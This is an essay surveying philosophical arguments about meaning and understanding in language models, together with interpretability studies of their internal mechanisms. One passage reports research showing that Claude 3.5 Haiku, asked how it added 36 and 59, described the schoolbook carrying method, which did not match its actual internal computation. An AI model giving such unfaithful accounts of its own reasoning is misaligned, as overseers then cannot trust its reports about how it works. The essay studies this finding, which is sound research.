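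In reply to that last point, Searle argued that brains have causal powers that produce understanding and that a program by itself does not. He held that people are machines that understand, and that whether something not made of neurons could also understand is an empirical question. But he did not specify which properties of neurons matter, so nobody can check whether a given computer lacks them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his later accounts also tie understanding closely to consciousness. Someone who uses "understanding" in the functional sense can therefore accept his conclusion and still expect a model to do well on new cases.

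### The dictionary and the octopus

In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked what would give symbols a meaning of their own. He compared the problem to learning Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where each definition leads to more characters and never to the things they refer to. Harnad argued that symbols mean something to a system only if some of them connect to things other than symbols, so the symbols in a system that has nothing else have meaning only for us. He called the task of supplying this connection the symbol grounding problem.

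Harnad thought that only some words need a direct connection to things in the world. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn "zebra" from the description "a striped horse" and pick one out at first sight. But he thought that the chain of definitions must end in abilities to detect things and act on them, which text cannot supply. Harnad also wrote *Language writ large*, the 2025 article that denies models any such grounding.

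In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière apply to language models a theory of representation that philosophers developed for animals. The title refers to the vectors that models compute with, where older programs used symbols. Some cells in a frog's eye fire when a small dark thing moves past. On this theory, the cells represent flies if they carry information about flies and if frogs have the cells because that information helped their ancestors eat. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a model's internal states can also represent things in the world, because post-training gives them a similar history. If raters reward true answers about hormones, training keeps the states that track the facts about hormones, and tracking those facts becomes their function. They think pretraining alone may do the same in limited domains.

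The reply shows how a state inside a model could be about something even if the model has no camera or body. But it faces an old problem. A frog will snap at any small dark pellet, so it is unclear whether its cells represent flies or merely dark specks. Similarly, raters reward answers that look true to them. If the answers that look true usually are true, one could describe the function of the model's states in terms of either.

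Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alexander Koller of Saarland University made a related argument about language models in 2020. In their thought experiment, two people on separate islands exchange messages over an underwater cable. An octopus that has never seen anything on land taps the cable and learns to predict the messages well enough to cut in and impersonate one of them. It can keep up small talk, but when a bear attacks the other person and she asks how to defend herself with some sticks, the octopus has no idea what she means.

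The argument depends on separating form, which is all that travels down the cable, from communicative intent, which is what a speaker wants to get across. Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation

M ⊆ E × I

where E is the set of expressions, I is the set of communicative intents, and M contains each pair of an expression and an intent that it can convey. "It's cold in here" might go with the wish that somebody close the window. Understanding an expression means getting from it to the intent. The training text contains only expressions, while intents concern things outside language, so they concluded that a model cannot learn M from form alone. In slides on the paper, Bender adds that babies need interaction to learn a language and that exposure through television or radio is not enough.

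Bender and Koller's bear example was partly a prediction about behaviour, and that prediction has not held up. Current models give sensible advice about using sticks to fend off a bear. Bender and Koller claimed that no amount of form would be enough, so the prediction still fails even though the models have read far more about bears than the octopus overheard. A harder test, described in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (Piantadosi and Hill, 2022), is whether the octopus can say which object is a coconut. Knowing which words go with "coconut" won't help, because the octopus doesn't know what those words refer to either.

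### Meaning as a place in a network

Piantadosi and Hill reply that the octopus test rests on the assumption that words get their meaning from what they refer to. Many words, such as "justice", refer to nothing that anyone could point at, and "perpetual motion machine" cannot refer to anything at all. Even "postage stamp" is less tied to objects than it seems. We can imagine stamps that are made of glass, are larger than a house, or are made out of scent by intelligent ants. They would all be stamps because people (or ants) pay for them and attach them to letters to get the letters delivered. When credit cards arrived, everybody who knew the term "postage stamp" could see at once that a credit card would buy one.

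On this view, known as conceptual role theory, a concept's meaning comes largely from its relations to other concepts. Physics offers a clean example in

f = m · a

which relates force, mass and acceleration without defining any of them. Most people who use the equation could say little about what forces ultimately are, but their thoughts about it are not meaningless. A model that has learned how stamps, letters, payment and delivery go together would then have part of the meaning of "stamp". The octopus doesn't know what a coconut looks like, but it knows other things about coconuts, much as people knew something about water before they knew that it was H₂O.

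A model could learn such relations from text because human concepts shaped the text. Piantadosi and Hill compare this to inferring gravity from the movements of the moon. They also cite work on dynamical systems in which researchers reconstructed the geometry of a system with several dimensions from a record of one dimension. Text might likewise preserve much of the structure of thought, even though it records only a small part of what people think. They say that whether it does is an empirical question, and they think the evidence so far supports a partial yes.

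But the same relations can fit different things. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a planet just like Earth, except that the liquid in its lakes is a different chemical, XYZ. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on both planets would have drawn the same inferences with the word "water", but on Earth it referred to H₂O and on the other planet to XYZ. The modular addition network is a simpler case, since its circuit fits numbers and the notches on a dial equally well. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) raises a related objection to theories that identify meaning with a pattern of inferences. Some moves in the pattern begin outside language, as when somebody sees a cat and says "this is a cat".

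Piantadosi and Hill can accept much of this, because they treat reference as one optional part of a word's role and do not claim that models capture human meaning perfectly. Their reply seriously weakens the claim that a model's words have no meaning at all, but it leaves open whether the word "cortisol" in a model's output is about cortisol.

### Inheriting reference from other people

Suppose ants at a picnic happen to trace the words "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" in the sand, while a logic student called Luke sends the same sentence in a text message. Luke has made a mistake, because Gödel proved it, but the ants haven't, because their pattern isn't about anybody. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, ask whether a model that produces this sentence is more like Luke or the ants.

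Suppose Luke has only ever read that one false sentence about Peano. His single substantive belief about "Peano" fits Gödel, yet he has still said something false about Peano. According to the theory known as externalism, his word refers to Peano because he got it from people who got it from other people, in a chain that leads back to Peano. We also defer to experts about what words refer to. Someone who can't tell an elm from a beech still says something false if she points to an elm and calls it a beech, because "beech" refers to whatever tree botanists use it for.

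Mandelkern and Linzen challenge the argument that models have access only to form. The words in the training text have histories that connect them to people, trees and hormones, and a speaker can use a word to refer to something without knowing that history. The main question is then whether a model belongs to the community that uses the words. They think its ordinary-looking use of language is evidence that it does, but they don't claim to have a decisive argument.

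Even if they are right, their result helps defenders less than it seems to. Mandelkern and Linzen ask whether a model's words refer, and leave aside whether the model itself refers to anything. Luke's message is about Peano even though he understands nothing of Peano's work. A receptionist who types "ACTH" from a dictated letter has written about ACTH, even if she can't interpret the blood test. If reference requires so little understanding, a model's words can refer even if the model lacks functional understanding.

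Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, make a different objection. They say that models circumvent the grounding problem by exploiting content that people have already grounded. For a person in situation h, let P_human(h) be the set of claims that an ideally informed human could draw from reliable sources, and P_AI(h) the set of claims that a reader takes from the model's output. The output is sound when

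P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h)

and a hallucination is any claim in the first set that is missing from the second. On this definition, a lucky guess that happens to be true is still a hallucination, while a sound answer can be false if the best human sources have it wrong.

Their framework is most useful for ambiguous requests. Suppose two patients type "Can I stop taking my steroids now?" One has finished a five-day course for asthma and probably can. The other has Addison's disease, and stopping could kill her. The model receives the same tokens from both. To be safe, it should say only what lies in the intersection

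⋂ P_human(h), over every situation h that would produce this prompt

which here includes "it depends on why you take them" and excludes a plain yes.

The framework is weaker as an argument about meaning. Floridi and colleagues include an arrow for people's direct experience of the world and none for the model's, and they deliberately leave out how models work inside. The diagram therefore expresses their view that models lack contact with the world, so it cannot be evidence for that view. People also rely on others for the meaning of many words. As van Duijn and colleagues point out, we can refer to the Andromeda galaxy without perceiving it, because we belong to a community that has long used the name. But people have direct contact with at least some things, like the horses and stripes in Harnad's example, and a text-only model does not.

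### Does meaning need a speaker's intention?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye think the outputs of language models are meaningless for a reason that concerns intentions and has little to do with contact. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025), they imagine that Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everybody else can see that it is a cricket bat and supposes that she means the cricket bat, which would make her sentence true. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect that most people will still judge what she said to be false. If so, what she said depended on what she intended, even though her listeners had a more natural interpretation available.

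The same goes for many other words. When Sita says "Malik is quite tall" about a boy of 130 centimetres, her sentence is true if she means tall for a five-year-old and false if she is comparing him with adults. "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canada but may be about a car in Britain. Hattiangadi and Schoubye generalise from such examples, arguing that marks on paper could belong to endless possible languages, so speakers' intentions and other attitudes must determine which one is in use. They conclude that models' outputs have no literal meaning because models lack the right attitudes.

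Piantadosi and Hill would question whether models lack everything that Sita has. Suppose a model writes "A bat is stuck in the window" in a story. Researchers could check whether its internal state carried features of the animal or of the sports equipment. They could then swap one for the other and see whether the rest of the story changed to match, with flapping wings for the animal or a broken pane for the equipment. If it did, the sentence would have been about one kind of bat before anybody read it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that a state can steer later words without being an intention. The two sides would then disagree about what an intention is, and no further experiment on the model would resolve that.

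Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever go much further in *Going Whole Hog* (2025). *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) quotes their thesis that ChatGPT is "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent—on par with humans", with its own beliefs and desires. They start from the observation that ChatGPT answers questions and makes suggestions. Answering a question correctly normally requires knowledge, knowledge implies belief, and action implies intention, so they conclude that ChatGPT has knowledge, beliefs and intentions, though they make no claim about consciousness. They reject arguments that start from the details of computation or from a theory of mind.

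The weak point is the first step, from answering questions to knowing things. Searle had already remarked that we say a door "knows" when to open because it has a photoelectric cell, and that nothing follows about doors. An automated telephone line answers questions too. Cappelen and Dever insist that ChatGPT literally answers questions. Perhaps it does, but we link answering to knowing because of our experience with people, and a sceptic can deny that the link holds for machines. To answer their argument, the sceptic still has to say which condition for knowledge a model fails and why people who fail the same condition still count as knowing things.

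One can also deny that a sentence's meaning depends so heavily on its speaker. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* discusses cases in which a doctor accidentally says something unintended. If a doctor says "left kidney" but means the right one, the nurse still hears a meaningful and dangerous sentence. Here the words seem to determine the meaning, whereas the speaker's intention seemed to do so in the example of Sita's bat.

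### Parrots and their readers

The best-known phrase in the debate, "stochastic parrot", comes from a 2021 paper by Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell ("stochastic" means involving chance). *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* describes a language model as a system that haphazardly stitches together sequences of words from its training data, using probabilities of how they combine, without reference to meaning.

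That description makes one claim about how models produce text and another about meaning. The claim about production, taken literally, is false of the modular addition network, and it is the one that people who dislike the phrase usually attack. In *on flocks*, the writer Eryk Salvaggio recalls complaining to Bender that anyone who uses the phrase hears from a hundred people that models do not work that way. Singal reports in *Here's An Example Of How To Make A Debate Less Stupid* that the researcher David Manheim found that people often repeat the phrase without a particular argument in mind, and wrote a paper to separate the arguments it might stand for.

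Bender herself told WHYY, in *Artificial voices sound like us, but they lack fundamental qualities*, that the phrase is "a way to make vivid the notion" that these systems do not understand. In El País's *Emily Bender y Alex Hanna* (2026), she explained why the output nonetheless convinces people. Languages pair form with meaning, and in a language we know well we stop noticing the form. We also reflexively consider what the author believes and must have wanted to convey, even when a model has only manipulated forms. She told El Español, in *Emily Bender, experta en IA* (2026), that we imagine a mind behind the text and that companies encourage this by design, for instance by having chatbots say "I".

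None of this implies that models copy their sentences or that what they write is always wrong. Bender's complaint to El Español was only that a model does not always give true or useful information. Finding general procedures inside networks therefore does not refute her claim about meaning. The support for that claim has to come from the argument about form and intent, and calling a model a parrot adds nothing to that argument. Piantadosi and Hill reply that models, unlike parrots, have rich internal states that causally shape what they write.

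Followers of Ludwig Wittgenstein start from the same observation about readers but reach nearly the opposite conclusion. In Wittgenstein's example, a builder calls out "Slab!" and his assistant brings one. The word's meaning is the part it plays in their work, so there is no need to look for a further meaning in either man's head. Suppose a model writes "measure her cortisol at eight in the morning", the doctor asks why, the model explains, and a nurse takes the blood. On this view, the sentence has meaning because of what people do with it. Bender thinks the human's contribution explains why the model's text only seems to have meaning, while a Wittgensteinian thinks it is part of how any text comes to have meaning.

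The Wittgensteinian view fits the way people learn language, since, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, others teach us by responding to what we say and do. But it risks attributing meaning too readily, because a ticket machine that displays "Please take your change" also plays a part in a human activity. Presumably, a participant differs from the machine in that others can hold it to the rules and it corrects itself when they do. A model can do this within a conversation but usually loses the correction afterwards. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can also explain why the exchange is useful without granting it meaning, since they think people can gain true beliefs and even knowledge from meaningless output, as a forester can learn a tree's age from its rings.

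### Images, tools and results

The octopus had only the messages on the cable, but most leading models now take images as well as text. A model trained on captioned photographs can pick out the coconut in a picture, so much of the octopus argument no longer applies to words for visible things. It applies more strongly to a word such as "cortisol", which names something invisible to the naked eye.

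Tools can help connect such words to the things they refer to. When the software around a model fetches a blood test result, the number in the prompt depends on the patient's blood, which an analyser measured. A different sodium level would have produced different tokens and perhaps a different diagnosis. The doctor also learns her patient's sodium level from the analyser, but unlike the model, she has seen patients faint, sweat and ask for salt.

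Training on checked results adds something that pictures and tools do not, because the weights change according to what the model's output does. This grounding may be nearly complete in programming, where a test can show whether the model's code sorted a list correctly. Medicine rarely offers such a quick and certain check. Rewards for medical answers tend to come from raters or answer keys, so the model learns what people have judged to be true of patients rather than learning from the patients themselves. Whether a model's words are grounded therefore has to be assessed subject by subject.

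These changes only partly satisfy Harnad, who requires the ability to act on things as well as detect them. Mollo and Millière regard images and bodies as neither necessary nor sufficient for grounding. A picture enters the network as numbers, just as text does, and something still has to give the resulting states the function of tracking what is in the picture. Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that models can intend to refer to things, partly because models have learned only from text. They would lose that reason but could keep the rest of their case. The changes don't affect Searle's argument, because he answered the robot reply by treating the camera's signals as more symbols.

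### What evidence could settle

Experiments can test whether a model's internal states are related to one another in the way conceptual role theory requires, whether they track facts about the world, and whether they influence what the model writes. Van Duijn and colleagues attribute to the computer scientist Ellie Pavlick the view that such studies, and not thought experiments alone, should decide the grounding dispute. The results could also count against the claim that models know what words mean. If a model's states for "artery" and "vein" turned out to be disorganized but still produced good sentences, Piantadosi and Hill would have to give up their claim about those words, because they base it on internal relations and not on fluent output.

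Experiments on models cannot show whether the right relations are enough for meaning, or whether reference by inheritance counts. The answers depend on a theory of meaning, and the evidence for such theories comes mostly from people. A woman who has been blind from birth can use the word "red" in conversation and correct a child who says that blood is green. She clearly means something by "red", so a speaker can mean red without having seen it. But this case transfers poorly to a model, because she has touched and heard many other things, and Harnad could say that these ground her language as horses and stripes ground "zebra". No known human speaker has learned a language without sensing anything, so no human case matches that of a text-only model.

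Experiments have even less bearing on Searle's Chinese room argument. He assumed from the start that the room's answers were perfect, and he let his opponents choose any program they liked. He had therefore already granted anything that a higher test score or a neater circuit inside a model could show.

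## What have researchers found inside the models?

How a model produces its answers matters to anyone who asks about functional understanding, though a neater internal mechanism would not persuade Searle that the model understands. Two models can give identical answers to familiar questions, one by recall and the other by a general method, and give different answers only when a question is unfamiliar. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out in advance which kind of model they have. They work out which internal parts of a network produce an answer, then test their account by changing those parts.

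### Reading a state and changing it

Suppose researchers want to know whether a model that has read "The keys to the cabinet" keeps track of the fact that the subject is plural. They run many sentences through the network and record its internal state at one layer, a list of numbers h. Then they fit a simple classifier, called a probe, to guess from h alone whether the subject was singular or plural. A common kind computes

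p(plural) = 1 / [1 + exp(−(w · h + b))]

where w gives each number in h a weight and b is a constant. If the probe guesses right on sentences that played no part in fitting it, the state contains the information.

A model may not use information that researchers can find in its internal state. A statistician could estimate a patient's income from the address on her chart, but that doesn't mean her income affected the diagnosis. Millière and Buckner therefore require a further test, in which researchers alter the information and watch the output. For example, if researchers erase the information about whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural and leave the rest of the state alone, a model that relied on it should start getting its verbs wrong. Lasri and colleagues found this effect in 2022.

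Millière and Buckner hold that a state represents something only if it can misrepresent it, so researchers can also test for representations by studying errors. Suppose a model writes "are" after a singular subject. Researchers can check whether the probe classifies the subject as plural from the model's internal state, then shift that state towards singular and see whether the model writes "is". If both happen, they have evidence that the error came from an internal state that misrepresented the subject.

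The classic use of these methods involved Othello, a board game in which two players place discs on an 8-by-8 grid. In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer, called Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves, with no picture or description of the board. Neel Nanda and colleagues then showed that linear probes could read the position of the discs from the network's internal state. When researchers edited that state to flip one square, the network's next move changed to one that would have been legal on the altered board.

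Millière and Buckner treat this as a prime example of a world model in a minimal sense, because the network's states mirror the structure of the board and the network relies on those states to make legal moves. They also report that later work found a "bag of heuristics" in the network, a large collection of local and sometimes conflicting rules, rather than a single consistent method of tracking the board. There is also no evidence that the network chooses between moves by simulating future play.

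Training data made a large difference too. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, compared two of the Othello networks. The one trained on synthetic games played nearly perfect games even when the researchers forced unexpected moves on it. The one trained on championship games failed at once, and it usually did not treat two openings that led to the same board as equivalent. The two networks had performed similarly on ordinary tests of legal moves and probes of the board.

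### Tracing an answer through Claude 3.5 Haiku

Othello-GPT could only play Othello. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied a commercial model in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*: Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024 as its lightweight model. A single neuron in such a network typically responds to a mix of unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by storing them as overlapping patterns.

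To get round this, the researchers trained a second network to imitate Claude's neurons, using a method that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues had developed on an 18-layer model in *Circuit Tracing*. The second network had 30 million units, called features. Only a few were active at a time, and many responded to something a person could name, such as Texas. For each prompt, the researchers calculated how much each active feature contributed to later ones, dropped the weak links and grouped related features by hand. The resulting diagram, called an attribution graph, describes the second network rather than Claude, so Lindsey and colleagues treated it as a hypothesis and tested it by suppressing or adding features in Claude itself.

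In the researchers' introductory example, Claude completes the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, Claude named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, taken from a prompt about Oakland, it answered "Sacramento". Claude's answers would not have changed in this way if it had only memorised a similar sentence. But the graph also contained a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so Claude used a shortcut as well as the two-step inference.

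In another case, Claude appears to have planned beyond the next token. Asked to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Claude started the second line. Suppressing them and adding a feature for "green" changed the last word, but only when the researchers did this at the line break. They found such planning features in about half the poems they examined. In the others, they could not tell whether Claude had not planned or their tools had failed to detect the planning.

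Matthieu Queloz and Pierre Beckmann recount the most relevant example for medicine in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*. The prompt described a 32-year-old woman, 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right of her abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure was 162/98, and her liver enzymes were slightly raised. Claude had to say which symptom a doctor should ask about if they could ask about only one more. Its leading answer was visual disturbances, followed by protein in the urine. Both are signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous disorder of pregnancy that was not named in the prompt.

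The links behind Claude's answer, "visual disturbances", ran from the symptoms to features for preeclampsia, and from there to features for its other signs. If Claude had chosen the answer because those words often appear near the other symptoms in medical text, the links should have run straight from the symptoms to the answer. Features for a rival explanation, a disorder of the bile system, were also active. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, Claude's top question became whether the patient had lost her appetite, which fits the rival diagnosis.

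This is good evidence that the unnamed disease was an intermediate step towards the answer, and that changing this step changes the question in a medically sensible way. It doesn't show that Claude understands why preeclampsia disturbs vision. A link between a disease and its signs could come from a memorised list, and the researchers traced only one prompt, which described a fairly standard case. Queloz and Beckmann therefore think the evidence supports trusting Claude only for this type of diagnosis in this type of case.

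Claude's steps in arithmetic were odder. To add 36 and 59, it used two paths. One drew on stored associations between sums and answers to estimate that the total was near 92. The other used only the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer must end in 5. Combining these results gave 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5. When asked how it had done the sum, Claude described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the one, and adding the tens.

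Claude's explanation describes a correct way to add, but not the way Claude added. Its training text is full of the schoolbook method and contains no descriptions of Claude's internal paths, so Claude was likely to describe that method. A teacher who hears a pupil explain carrying can reasonably infer that the pupil carries when adding. The same inference fails for Claude, whose explanation is evidence only that it can explain the method.

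### One adder for months, weekdays and hours

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) describes an addition mechanism that Llama-3.1-8B, an openly available model, uses even when a problem isn't written as a sum like 36 + 59. One example is "What month is six months after August?" Researchers already knew that the model represents months as points on a circle, and that small networks trained on modular addition had added by rotating round such circles. It was therefore natural to guess that Llama would rotate six places round the calendar.

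When asked which month is six months after August, Llama treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February. Feucht and colleagues showed this by copying parts of the model's internal state from one run to another. They ran the model on "6+8=", copied the part that carried the sum, and inserted it into a run on a different question about months. The model then tended to answer "February", about as often as it answers month questions correctly without intervention. They also copied from "six months after August" into an ordinary sum. Over 60% of such transplants from months produced the predicted number or that number plus 100 (here, 14 or 114), and none produced a month.

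The case also shows how a probe can mislead. A probe could find the circle of months at the word "August" in successive layers, but Llama did the addition at the last token of the question, in layer 18, where no circle of months was yet present. A researcher who used only the probe would have drawn the wrong conclusion about how Llama did the addition.

Only 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in the layer, do the addition for plain numbers, months, weekdays and hours. They fall into clusters, each of which computes the sum on a circle of a different size, as in the modular addition network. Llama's circles repeat every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 numbers, which suits decimal arithmetic. On the circle of 5, the number 14 has the same position as 4, 9 and 19. The circle of 20 separates those four, and larger circles separate 14 from 34 and 54. Feucht and colleagues also changed the angles by hand.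 For "four months after March", they would replace the angles for 7 with those for 6 and expect the model to output June instead of July. This worked across all the tasks, but they had to multiply the change by ten, which suggests that other parts of the network also influence the answer.

When the number to add was at most one full cycle, Llama correctly answered 82% of the questions about months, 92% of those about weekdays and 97% of those about hours. Most of its errors came when the answer had to pass the end of the cycle, as with two months after December. Larger additions also caused errors, but the researchers found that the model had often added correctly. For wrongly answered questions such as "twenty months after October", 63% of the transplants revealed the correct sum, here 30, which the model had then failed to convert to June.

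If understanding is compression, this is about the best evidence of understanding in a general-purpose model, because one small mechanism does work that could have required a separate table for each subject. The model handles addition better than it handles the calendar, and a score of 82% alone would not have shown which caused the errors.

### Does the taxi model have a map of Manhattan?

Researchers disagreed over whether a network's mistakes on taxi routes showed that it lacked a map or only that it sometimes failed to track its position. Vafa and colleagues represented Manhattan as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 streets. They trained transformers on rides, each written as a starting point, a destination and a list of directions such as N, NW and E. One learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes on a map with slightly altered distances, and a third from random walks.

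All three models did very well by the usual measures. Each model's most probable turn was almost always legal, and a probe could identify the taxi's current intersection more than 90% of the time. The model trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97% of new trips.

Vafa and colleagues argued that such measures are too easy to satisfy. They imagined a grid with 1,000 rows and seven columns, in which players drop discs into any column that still has room. A program that picked columns at random would know nothing about the board, yet its moves would be legal in more than 99% of positions. A better test uses the fact that two routes ending at the same intersection, with the same destination, leave a taxi in the same situation. Let L_W(q) be the set of legal ways to continue from situation q, and L_m(s) the set of continuations that the model accepts after route s. The model has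 recovered the map when

L_m(s) = L_W(q), for every situation q and every route s that leads to it

The researchers sampled pairs of routes and checked whether the model accepted the same continuations after both. The version trained on random walks scored 0.50 out of 1, and the version trained on shortest routes scored 0.10.

The researchers also drew the street map implied by the random-walk version's routes. Some streets labelled northwest ran east, and others would have needed flyovers. To test whether occasional errors on an accurate map could explain this, they added random errors to legal routes at the same rate as the model's and drew the map again. The result was much closer to Manhattan. Finally, they introduced detours by forcing the model to take its least probable legal turn. Doing this three quarters of the time reduced the random-walk version's share of valid routes from 99%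 to 51%. For the version trained on shortest routes, forcing 10% of turns cut the share to 6%. They concluded that their transformers were "very far from recovering the true street map of New York City".

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the random-walk version. For each intersection, they averaged the network's internal states when the taxi was there and subtracted the overall average, which left a direction u that stood for that intersection. Using these averages, they could read the taxi's position with at least 90% accuracy at 99.6% of intersections. They then tried to move the taxi by editing the state. They chose intersections X and T that were each one turn from the destination but needed different turns to reach it. With the taxi at X, they changed the state to

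h + 1.5 u_T − 1.5 u_X

which removes X and adds T. In a comparison on 200 such cases, the network made the turn that was right for T 93% of the time. It never did so without the edit, and adding a random intersection produced that turn in only 8% of cases.

Streets were somewhat harder to recover. When the researchers inserted an intersection and fed the network a turn, the correct next intersection became the most active for 77% of streets and was among the five most active for 93%. They also found a separate "compass" that encodes the direction of the destination. Without it, the network still made legal turns but could rarely reach distant places.

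The network drove down streets that don't exist because it sometimes confused one intersection with another. It represents more than 4,500 intersections with overlapping patterns, so activating one partly activates others. Training rides started about nine turns from their destination, while the test trips had a median of 32. Late in a long ride, with the destination still far off, the signal for the current intersection weakened as the noise from others increased. Sometimes the signal for another intersection was stronger, and the network chose a turn that was legal there but illegal where the taxi was. Many such confusions did no harm because intersections that allow the same turns have similar patterns.

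In one group of failures, removing the wrong intersection from the network's internal state cut the probability of an illegal turn by just over half. This is close to the test for errors that Millière and Buckner propose, since the network went wrong because its internal state represented the wrong location. Strengthening the correct position after every turn also improved results on all of Vafa and colleagues' tests. The share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, success on detours from 63% to 72%, and the score for paired routes from 0.52 to 0.69.

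Beckmann and colleagues make the stronger case that this version contains a map. The earlier control ruled out only randomly scattered errors, and a model that has lost track of the taxi's position does not make random errors. But the repair was partial, and it relied on researchers who knew where the taxi was. A map that the model cannot use reliably is also of limited help to a passenger facing a detour.

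In the other two versions, Beckmann and colleagues could read the position with 90% accuracy at only 13% of intersections (when trained on shortest routes) and 17% (when trained on altered distances). This measure is stricter than the original probe because each intersection has to meet the standard separately. Vafa and colleagues' conclusion looks right for these two versions. The version that found the shortest route 97% of the time had the poorest map, so even excellent performance on ordinary trips did not indicate that a model had a map.

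Vafa and colleagues also gave language models puzzles about who sits where. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that fully specified the seating but scored only 0.21 on a test of whether it treated equivalent sets of clues alike. In light of the taxi dispute, GPT-4 may have had no coherent picture of the seating, or it may have had one and applied it badly, and its behaviour alone is not enough to tell which.

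### What a model is ready to say

Claude's account of its own addition raises the question of which internal states a model can put into words. To study this, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced a tool called the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026). In mathematics, a Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a function changes when each input changes slightly. According to MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), the lens measures how an internal state affects what the model eventually writes, averaged over many contexts. It picks out the concepts that the model is "poised to verbalize", whereas a probe can also pick up information that has no effect on the output.

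The states that the lens identifies make up what the researchers call J-space. They found it in a band of intermediate layers, according to *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, a commentary by the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026). For the commentary, the two exchanged several rounds of questions with one of Gurnee's co-authors. Gurnee and colleagues argue that J-space works like the "global workspace" in a theory of the brain. On that theory, a small set of representations is available for report, deliberate reasoning and flexible use, while most processing runs automatically and is unavailable for those purposes. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares this automatic processing with the circuits that adjust a reader's posture and breathing.

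If the argument is correct, it may explain why the model's account of how it added 36 and 59 didn't match its computation. The two paths that produced 95 could belong to the automatic part of the network, which would leave the model able to report only the schoolbook method. This remains a conjecture until someone applies the lens to such a sum. The finding matters to functional understanding because a concept available to many processes is more useful in a new case than one tied to a single routine.

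Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an explanation of the method, states that the result does not show whether Claude has subjective experiences. The question arises from the name, because global workspace theory is a theory of conscious access.

### Many mechanisms of uneven quality

Researchers have now found examples of all three of Beckmann and Queloz's tiers of understanding. For conceptual understanding, they found a feature that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge across languages, paraphrases and pictures, and strengthening it makes the model keep returning to the bridge. For understanding the state of the world, Othello-GPT updates an internal representation of the board as it receives moves. For principled understanding, the 28 neurons in Llama perform addition in many different contexts, much as the rotation circuit did in networks trained on modular addition.

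In their later paper, Queloz and Beckmann argue against treating each tier as a part that a language model either has or lacks. What researchers label "the Texas feature" is usually a family of related features with roughly the same function. Whole circuits also have substitutes. Chen and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for a small set of connections that could perform a task with everything else masked, then repeated the search while penalising connections they had already used. Over twenty searches, they found several sufficient circuits with little overlap.

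Such duplication complicates experiments in which researchers change one part of a model and observe the output. For example, to complete the sentence "John and Mary visited a shop, and John handed a drink to", GPT-2 has to retrieve "Mary", and certain components copy the name forward. If researchers suppress one of these components, others in later layers take over, so an unchanged answer doesn't show that the suppressed component was idle. For the same reason, researchers who find a good circuit that is active in only some cases cannot conclude that the model is guessing in the rest.

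The mechanisms also differ in quality, and one can override another. Kim and colleagues (2025) found a circuit that checks whether an argument is valid by its form alone, but mechanisms that respond to whether the statements are plausible can override it. For example, from "all apples are vegetations" and "all vegetations are institutions", it follows that some apples are institutions, but a model is less likely to accept this than an equally valid argument about apples and fruit. Rai and colleagues (2025) found that, in tasks that required balancing parentheses, strengthening the reliable mechanisms could raise a model's accuracy from about zero to nearly 100%. The model already contained the mechanisms it needed to succeed, even though it had failed almost every time.

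Queloz and Beckmann base their definition of AI understanding on these findings. On their definition, a model understands what it is doing in a given case when it has sound circuitry for the task, the case activates that circuitry correctly, and the circuitry controls the output. Circuitry is sound to the degree that its states match, not just by accident, the parts and relations of the subject that matter for the task, and that it reliably uses this match to get answers right. It may combine several rough methods. The two paths for 36 + 59 can qualify together because they jointly determine the answer, though neither would qualify alone.

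The definition separates how deep a model's understanding is from how strongly it influences the model's behaviour. Understanding is deeper when the underlying circuitry is more accurate and general. Its influence is stronger when that circuitry is reliably activated and prevails over competing circuitry. The random-walk taxi model has a deep understanding of Manhattan's streets, but the influence of that understanding on long trips is uncertain. Queloz and Beckmann want these distinctions to help people decide when to trust a model. The distinctions also suggest different repairs. A model that lacks the circuitry needs more pretraining, but post-training may be enough if the circuitry is present but inactive, misapplied or overridden. Some failures occur only because the model has too little room to compute, and a longer chain of thought can provide more.

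An experiment by Venhoff and colleagues (2026) supports the idea that recruiting an ability is a separate problem from having it. They broke the written reasoning of a fully trained model into a small set of moves, such as planning, checking and backtracking, and found signs of the same moves inside the base model. A simple classifier that chose the next move and nudged the base model towards it closed most of the gap between the two models.

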